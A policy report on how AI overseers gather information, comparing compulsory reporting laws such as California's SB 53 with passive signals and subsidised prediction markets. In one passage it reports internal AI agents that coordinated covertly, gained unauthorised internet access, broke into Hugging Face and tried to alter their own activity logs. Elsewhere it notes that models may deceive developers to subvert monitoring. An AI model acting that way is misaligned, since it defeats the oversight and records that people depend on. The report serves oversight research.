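# Purpose-Built Information Mechanisms and Passive Signals in AI Oversight

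## What AI overseers need to know and two ways of finding out

AI oversight means checking how companies develop and use artificial intelligence, and stepping in when the risks are too high. Regulators, government testing bodies, company boards, outside auditors and independent research groups all do this work. They depend on information held mostly by a few *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

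An overseer can get that information in two ways. It can create a mechanism to collect it, such as a law requiring developers to report accidents, or it can study the traces that developers, suppliers and investors leave in ordinary business, such as orders for computer chips. Researchers disagree about how much weight each deserves, and the answer depends partly on what the overseer wants to know.

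### An early proposal

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* when the European Union's AI law was still a proposal. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to run economic policy and traffic counts to plan roads, but had nothing comparable for AI. Officials convened experts when a question came up, which was slow and haphazard. AI researchers were already routinely producing usable data: openly posted papers, scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), and figures on the computing power, or *compute*, behind each result. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to collect and interpret this material. They distinguished *measurement*, gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from *monitoring*, repeating the measurement to track changes.

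They also predicted what would happen if governments did nothing. Companies would deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to address. The information gap would widen until some deployment took policymakers by surprise and led to hurried, ill-informed laws. Private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited commercial ends.

One limit in Whittlestone and Clark's proposal matters more now than it did then. In a footnote, they said that governments should examine what any customer could buy and should not seek privileged access to companies' internal property, although elsewhere they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats. This approach works when the systems that matter are on sale, but less well when companies use them internally first. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including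 Clark, write that developers use AI systems that do AI research before anyone else does, and that a great deal of automation could take place with no outward sign. They urge policymakers to consider compulsory, standardised reporting.

### What an overseer has to find out

The most basic thing overseers need to know is how capable unreleased models are. Developers use models internally before releasing them, and some may never be released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites Anthropic's internal hosting of its Mythos Preview model as a recent case, and warns that regulators may never see the gap between internal and public capabilities unless companies report it in a structured way. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a company could train and release a catastrophically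 dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

Public test scores are a weak substitute because they cover only public models and can become less informative as models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the policy research organisation RAND, traces scores on one well-known benchmark, an exam across 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. Leading models then all scored in the high 80s, so the exam barely distinguished between them.

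Overseers need to know how fast capabilities are improving as well as their current level, because the rate determines how long they have to respond. One measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time, where length means the time a human professional would need. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Another measure is the yearly fall in the compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking this fall but notes that better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all produce the same gain, so overseers cannot identify the cause from the figure alone.

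The cause matters because AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If they come to do most of it, progress could speed up. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote only a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people overseeing it only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%. Outsiders have these figures because Anthropic chose to publish them, and coverage across the industry is incomplete and uneven. Sarma and colleagues consider inference from indirect signals "far less reliable" on this question than monitoring inside the laboratories. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but they take indirect signals seriously elsewhere.

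Overseers also need to know what has gone wrong. In one incident that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe, OpenAI had set about 1,200 internal AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data) and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. That incident had an outside victim, but if a similar one stayed within the developer's own network, outsiders might never learn of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues caution that even the developer can undercount such incidents, because its count leaves out systems that evade detection.

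Last, overseers need forecasts of what is coming, and the answers depend surprisingly heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside one company, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. An agency that worries about weapons needs a forecast of the first stage, while a labour ministry can mostly work from a forecast of the last.

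### Purpose-built mechanisms and passive signals

A *purpose-built mechanism* is an instrument created to inform overseers. One example is a reporting duty, such as the requirement in California's SB 53 that frontier developers report certain serious incidents to the state. Another is a forecasting panel, whose organisers choose the participants, ask them fixed questions, collect their probabilities and score the answers once the outcome is known.

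A *passive signal* is a trace of activity that an overseer can draw inferences from, though people undertook the activity for reasons other than informing the overseer. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) gives the example of the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 used publicly traded share prices to work out that lithium was the fusion fuel in the new hydrogen bomb. Investors had traded those shares to make money, but Alchian could identify the fuel from the price of one company's shares.

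For their own, more modest example, Atkinson and O'Bryan collected over 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources and ran them through a commercial detector of AI-written text. In 2021 the detector flagged almost nothing. By 2026 it flagged on average 7% of the text in the Chinese documents and 5% in the American ones, and four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI assistance. The margins of error (2–12% and 1–11%) are too wide to rank the two countries, but the figures do provide evidence of AI use where formal disclosure isn't required. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

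The distinction lies in how an observation is made, so either approach can be used to measure the same quantity. For example, a developer can use its personnel records to report how many researchers it employs, or an outsider can estimate the number from LinkedIn profiles. Either approach can also be used to measure compute, but not in equal detail. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute from its spending but cannot see how the company divides it among uses. An overseer tracking the automation of research would most like to see that division.

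### Mixed cases

Some sources are hard to classify as either purpose-built or passive. A *prediction market* is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event occurs, so an observer can read the price as a probability. Commercial exchanges run many such markets on AI. One contract on the exchange Polymarket paid out if OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public by 30 June 2026; Struct, a site that tracks these trades, shows 432 traders and a volume of $365,000. The contract resembles a purpose-built mechanism because the exchange designed it to draw out predictions, but the exchange did not design it for overseers. Under the rules, a release called GPT-5.6 would have counted but one called GPT-6 would not, however capable the model was. Deciding by name is a sensible way to avoid disputes between bettors, but a regulator would care about the model's capability and hardly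 at all about its name.

Commercial exchanges choose questions that attract trade. Roughly 90% of the trading volume on Kalshi, another large exchange, comes from sports betting, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). Its AI contracts can also leave out the winning model. DeFi Rate (2026), which compiles results from both exchanges, reports that none of the three models listed in Kalshi's monthly contest for the best AI model won in October 2026, while Polymarket, which lets people bet on companies, paid out on Google. Some contracts also exclude the best-informed people. The one behind Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* forbids trading by anyone who holds material non-public information. The price on a commercial exchange is therefore best treated as a passive signal. A market becomes a purpose-built mechanism when an overseer,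 or someone acting for one, words the question and pays to attract informed traders.

A securities filing is mixed in another way. Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that in the original version the company warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The law compels such a filing, as it compels an incident report, but that alone does not make it an instrument of AI oversight, because its contents are chosen for investors rather than for AI regulators.

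### How far an observation should move an estimate

Comparing a statute with a share price requires a common measure. *Informativeness* is how much an observation should change a well-reasoned estimate of what the overseer wants to know. The standard way to express it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false.

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

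Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate. In its simplest form, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the claim is that a certain developer has automated most of its AI research, and the overseer starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9 (all figures here are invented). The overseer then learns that the developer has moved much of its compute from serving customers to internal use. Suppose 60% of developers that had automated most of their research would do this, compared with 20% of those that had not. The ratio of these two percentages is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

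Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 would have automated their research, and 60 of those would show the shift in compute. Of the other 900, 180 would also show it. That makes 240 developers with the shift, and 60 of them, or one in four, would have automated their research.

Suppose there is a second observation of the same strength, such as an outside auditor's survey in which staff say that AI does most of their work. Suppose also that it is independent of the first, meaning that within each kind of developer, those with the compute shift are just as likely as those without it to produce such a survey. Then 36 of the 60 and 36 of the 180 remain, so the probability is 50%.

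But suppose the second observation is a newspaper article that only repeats the news about compute. The article appears in all 240 cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 once the overseer knows about the compute, and the probability stays at 25%. Many real signals partly repeat what the overseer already knows. A second observation of this kind might have a remaining likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability from 25% to about 33%.

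The absence of a signal is also evidence, provided the overseer could have expected to see one. In the example, 760 developers show no shift in compute, and the claim is true of only 40 of them. An overseer who looks for a shift and finds none should lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%.

Echoes are a practical problem in AI. Large technology firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure by 2025, and leading developers were forecasting very powerful systems within a few years. Sarma and colleagues warn against counting the investment and the forecasts as two separate pieces of evidence, because the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts, and each then seems to justify the other. The same warning applies to one of their own findings. They are encouraged that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have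 all moved towards earlier dates, and they call these methods independent. But they also observe that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. The agreement between the methods is therefore still evidence, but it is weaker than three separate likelihood ratios multiplied together.

### Three tests and three positions

Informativeness, the first of three tests for any source, is always relative to a particular question. For example, a fall in the number of researchers might mean that AI has replaced them, but it could equally reflect a funding squeeze or a change of strategy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that human researchers may become more valuable until automation is nearly complete, in which case headcount could rise as AI takes over more of the work. A fall in headcount may then be about as likely without automation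 as with it, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The second test is resistance to *gaming*, which means changing what the overseer observes without changing the underlying fact. Sarma and colleagues recount how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and how that version differed substantially from the model it released. Companies can also game reports. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect that companies might understate how far they have automated research, for fear of government intervention, and suggest that third parties check the figures. Passive signals can be gamed too. Atkinson and O'Bryan concede that paraphrasing can defeat detectors of AI text, and that publishing the results could prompt officials to take countermeasures.

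The third test, cost, covers money, staff time, and the risk a source poses to commercial secrets and personal privacy. Chan, Padarath and colleagues assess the feasibility, sensitivity and limitations of 14 possible metrics of research automation. Metrics that are easy to collect are not always useful. Compute as a share of research spending can be calculated easily from existing accounts, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. A log of attempts by AI systems to subvert research would be more direct evidence of danger, but it requires elaborate monitoring and could expose a company's vulnerabilities. Overseers also need resources, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* acknowledges that a report is of little use to a regulator without the staff to assess it. By comparison, a journalist or an academic could repeat Atkinson and O'Bryan's document study every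 month without needing permission.

People reach different conclusions depending on how they weigh these tests. Some think overseers should rely mainly on purpose-built mechanisms, because the most important facts lie inside companies and outsiders cannot infer them well. Others would rely mainly on passive signals, because these are cheap to collect and do not depend on the overseen party being candid. Still others think overseers should combine the two, using passive signals to decide where to investigate and purpose-built mechanisms to establish the facts.

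## The case for compulsory reporting and outside assessment

A handful of companies know what their unreleased models can do and how much research those models now carry out. The traces outsiders see usually have several possible explanations, and the companies often have good reasons not to say which is correct. Supporters of compulsory reporting conclude that overseers have to ask for the facts and that the law has to require companies to answer.

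### Why companies hold back

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) lists four things that can discourage a developer from sharing safety information. Competitors might learn its commercial secrets, news of an accident might damage its reputation, and a frank disclosure might expose it to lawsuits. A company that reports while its rivals stay silent also bears all these risks alone. Every developer might prefer that all of them report, but none gains by being the first to do so.

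Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI is speeding up AI research the most useful measurement for anticipating sudden jumps in capability, and they see the same problem there. Laboratories are best placed to track this, but competition and fear of regulators may discourage them from developing the metrics at all, let alone sharing them. In this context, they argue that indirect signals would be "far less reliable", which supports monitoring inside laboratories more clearly than it supports compulsion. They suggest that voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by government might be enough.

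A further step in the argument for legal force is that an effective duty to report makes the absence of a report informative, which voluntary disclosure mostly fails to do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of developers have a serious internal accident in a given year and only 20% of those report it voluntarily. Out of 1,000 developers, 80 would be hiding an accident and 900 would have nothing to report, so a silent developer would still have about an 8% chance of having had one. If a legal duty raised the reporting rate to 90%, that chance would fall to about 1%.

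### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The strictest requirements apply to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

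The law deals with *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. It does not cover job losses or discrimination.

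A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the risks of internal use. The company decides what to promise in the framework but must then keep those promises. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a company relaxes a threshold and what reason it gives.

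When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A large developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a model used only within the company needs no report.

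A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a confidential online portal for these summaries and for incident reports. The law doesn't specify what an assessment should measure. A company that assesses less has less to summarise, although it must still do whatever its own framework promises.

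The duty to report accidents depends on the definition of a *critical safety incident*, and most of that definition requires actual harm. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass also counts. No harm is required when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the definition did not cover the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

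A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

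The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and only officials with a specific need may read the summaries. The Office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. This confidentiality addresses two of the worries Kolt and colleagues list, about commercial secrets and reputation, but it gives independent researchers far less information than officials. From 1 January 2027, the Office must give the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

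Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to file a required document, making materially false or misleading statements about risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt even if it proves wrong. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause names only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

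The law also gives overseers a source inside the company. A frontier developer may not punish or contractually silence employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the matter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. Employees whose jobs do not involve managing these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

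### New York, Illinois, Europe and Washington

New York and Illinois have adopted much of California's approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, for example, uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 casualties and $1 billion. The state laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report, who receives the reports and whether anyone checks them. The kinds of incident that count also differ, particularly between the American laws and the European Union's AI Act.

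| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | AI Act |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
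| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | From January 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate models |

New York's law gives the regulator more room to adapt than California's SB 53 does. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. The regulator can use these statements to list the companies that should be reporting. Without such a list, it may not notice that a report is missing. The state reduced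 the maximum penalties before the law took effect, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed its act in July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first of the three state laws to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments involving internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as part of a broader move away from relying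 on documents that developers write about themselves. However, a compliance audit can only establish whether a company did what the law and its own framework required, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission should hear of some models before their training ends. The company must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, restricting the model's access to the European market, and fining the company up to 3% of worldwide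 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore check a company's account against the model, a power SB 53 does not give California's officials.

The United States has no federal counterpart. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, the Office of Emergency Services can designate them, and a developer that meets them will satisfy the state requirement. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. For now, the federal government is more of a threat to the state laws than a substitute for them. *California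 State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

### Trust but verify

The principle behind SB 53, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended it before the legislature acted. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the principle and advise on how to apply it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They begin with what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

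Their solution is to make producing evidence the first task of regulation. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, along with the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify these disclosures. Lawmakers can use the results to write more specific rules later, and other governments can learn from California's experience. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

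The argument is attractive because lawmakers need not know in advance which risks are real, but it depends on verification, which SB 53 does little to provide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic means of checking compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law largely supports this objection, since it does not provide for routine inspections or require outside tests of a model. Singer and colleagues, whose report is sympathetic to the law, also call SB 53 a first step and say California needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Since finishing their work on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which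 must apply the law, and another has joined Anthropic, which must obey it.

California has since begun to set up outside assessment through two new laws, which Moses describes. SB 813 provides for state-approved organisations that can verify AI systems, though developers need not use them, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend further measures. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the resulting proposals, which include state safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. They would also give the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors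 without human input. Most of these recommendations would need legislation, and a California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

### Deciding who should receive what

Kolt and colleagues proposed a reporting system before any of the three state laws existed, and in some respects it is more ambitious. Under SB 53, companies send confidential information to the state. Kolt and colleagues' proposal would also have developers share safety information with one another and with independent experts, so that companies could learn from each other's accidents.

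The proposal would share information according to its commercial sensitivity. Only governments would receive details of a model's development, such as the design, data and compute of current and upcoming training runs. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards and accident reports, including reports of near misses. The cybersecurity examples include any use of an AI system to enter a network without authorisation, whether or not anybody was hurt. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would exclude many such cases.

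Several features of the design address companies' reasons for not reporting accidents. Under a rule of *reciprocity*, only developers that contribute information would receive any, so a company could not learn from its rivals' accidents while hiding its own. Reports passed to competitors and experts could omit the developer's name, while trusted government bodies would see it. In a voluntary version, companies could pay a deposit on joining and recover it gradually by taking part in good faith. A compulsory version could protect companies from legal liability arising from their reports and punish those that misreport. Approved auditors could help detect misreporting.

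Kolt and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the scheme. Safety information and commercial information overlap, since a technique for making a model obey instructions is both a safeguard and a selling point. Competitors may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous report from the tests it describes, which seems especially likely in an industry with so few leading companies. The most awkward objection is that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing rigorously. Protection from liability would reduce this problem, but companies could still avoid tests that might embarrass them. A stronger remedy is to require the tests as well as the disclosure, or to have someone else run them.

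### Reporting on the automation of research

SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of internal risk but does not specify which quantities to report. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or do not specify indicators. In September 2026 they proposed standardised reporting to governments and third-party auditors, with indicators in three groups.

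The first group would help overseers judge whether automated research could set off a rapid acceleration. It covers how much three bottlenecks slow progress: shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. It also includes the *returns to research effort* (*r*), which compares the growth of the AI research workforce with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates as long as *r* stays above 1.

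Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. The uncertainty is large, and better estimates require data on how companies divide research spending between human staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Outsiders cannot see that division, so *r* is perhaps the best example of a fact that overseers have to ask for.

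The second group would show whether an acceleration had begun. It includes the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. The third group concerns human control. Companies would report how they decide to expand their internal use of AI systems as researchers, where those systems influence high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee them, and what incidents have occurred.

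Some of this information is too sensitive to publish. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of compute among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Governments could collect these as industry-wide totals, which would protect individual companies but could also hide which company's figures had changed most.

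All of these reports would still start from the company's own measurements. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to examine AI systems before companies use them internally, or placing auditors inside companies permanently. They compare these auditors to the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at American nuclear power plants. Outside assessors can already examine internal data when a company agrees, as in METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but a legal requirement would also cover companies that would not agree.

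They would reserve the strictest duties for companies whose systems lead in AI research ability or exceed a set threshold for it. California's law instead selects companies by training compute and revenue, which are easier to establish but only loosely related to how much research a model can do. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and each year after, whether to change these definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify which companies the law covers.

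## The case for purpose-built markets and forecasting panels

Compulsory reports mostly describe things that have already happened. An official deciding whether to require independent testing needs estimates of how likely a serious accident is next year and how much the testing would reduce that risk. Advocates of prediction markets and forecasting panels want overseers to pay people for those estimates.

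They also argue that payment draws out knowledge that is spread among many people. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of seasonal flu. Doctors, laboratory staff, pharmacists and patients each know something about where an outbreak is heading, often little more than a hunch. Reporting forms don't ask for hunches, but people who can earn money by being right have a reason to act on them. Knowledge about AI is similarly scattered among researchers, customers, chip suppliers and investors.

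Whoever pays for a forecast can choose the question. A share price, by contrast, reflects everything that might affect a company's profits, so an overseer concerned with one risk has to separate its effect from the rest. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal on forecasting for national security, would have the officials who use the forecasts help write the questions.

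These methods have a good enough general record to take the argument seriously. Economist Robin Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) cites a comparison in which a market on US presidential elections was more accurate than major opinion polls 451 times out of 591. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some very important areas.

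### How a prediction market works

A contract might pay $1 if California receives a critical safety incident report in 2027, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, a trader who thinks the probability is 70% buys, because she expects each contract to pay 70 cents on average. Her purchases use up the cheapest offers, and the price rises. A trader who thinks the probability is 50% sells, and the price falls. Trading stops when nobody thinks the price is wrong by enough to justify risking more money. If that happens at 65 cents, the market's estimate is roughly 65%.

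A market's price gives more weight to people who stake more. Advocates see this as an advantage over a simple poll, because traders who know a lot have reason to bet heavily and traders who are often wrong run out of money.

Most exchanges only match buyers with sellers, which works badly for specialist questions. A regulator's question might interest a few dozen people, and anyone who knows something may find nobody to trade with. Economists call this the *thin market* problem. Chen and Pennock describe a further obstacle, the *no-trade theorem*. When traders can only win money from each other, a rational trader who receives an offer should wonder what the other side knows, and if everyone reasons like this, nobody trades. Markets on sports and elections avoid this problem because many people bet for fun, but few would bet for fun on an AI company's internal security. A sponsor can get around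 the no-trade problem by adding money, so that informed traders can expect to profit as a group.

### Hanson's automated market maker

Hanson, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed a way for a sponsor to do this. An *automated market maker* is a program that always quotes a price and always trades at it, so even a single trader has someone to trade with. For a question with two outcomes, the program uses this cost function:

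C = b × ln(exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

Here q₁ is the number of "yes" contracts that traders hold, q₂ is the number of "no" contracts, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a number that the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of the next small amount of "yes" is:

price of "yes" = exp(q₁/b) ÷ (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

The "yes" and "no" prices always add up to $1.

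Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. Both exponentials equal 1, so the price of "yes" is 50 cents, and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.31. A trader who believes the probability is 80% buys "yes" until the price reaches 80 cents. This happens when exp(q₁/100) is four times exp(q₂/100), which is still 1, so she needs 100 × ln 4, or about 139 contracts. Her purchase raises C to 100 × ln 5, or 160.94, so she pays about $92, an average of 66 cents per contract.

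If the event happens, she receives $139, a profit of $47. If it does not, she loses her $92. Given her belief, her expected profit is 0.8 × 47 − 0.2 × 92, or about $19. It would have been about $17 if she had stopped at 70 cents and about $15 if she had continued to 90 cents. Someone who trades once and cares only about average profit therefore does best by moving the price to exactly what she believes. Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who can return later might bluff first and then profit from other people's mistakes.

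The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price of the true outcome almost to $1. If the two outcomes start at equal prices, the loss cannot exceed b × ln 2, or about $69 here, however many trades are made. Suppose a second trader pushes the price back from 80 to 60 cents, and the event then happens. The first trader still gains $47, the second loses $29, and the sponsor pays the $18 difference. The sponsor would have paid the same $18 if one person had moved the price straight from 50 to 60 cents. Hanson emphasises that a group's estimate costs the sponsor no more than an individual's.

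Chen and Pennock call choosing b "more art than science". If b were 10, a trader could move the price from 50 to 80 cents for about $9, and a few careless bets would swing it. If b were 10,000, the same move would cost about $9,200, and the sponsor could lose about $6,900. The sponsor must also choose the opening price. Hanson shows that her expected cost is lowest when she opens at her own best estimate. If b is 100 and she opens at an honest estimate of 10%, her expected loss is at most about $33, although she could lose up to $230 if the unlikely event happened.

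*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013) describes two prediction markets funded by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. DAGGRE covered foreign events, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month. SciCast covered science and technology and aimed for ten times as many questions and users. DAGGRE paid its users, but not according to how well they did, and SciCast planned to pay them nothing. Neither therefore fully tested the claim that paying for accuracy draws out knowledge.

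### Proposals for subsidised AI markets

The 2026 proposal *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* applies these ideas to jobs. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how AI will affect employment, and few of them have a financial reason to work out the details. Officials need those details because retraining a bookkeeper takes years, and the money spent on it is wasted if AI also eliminates the new occupation.

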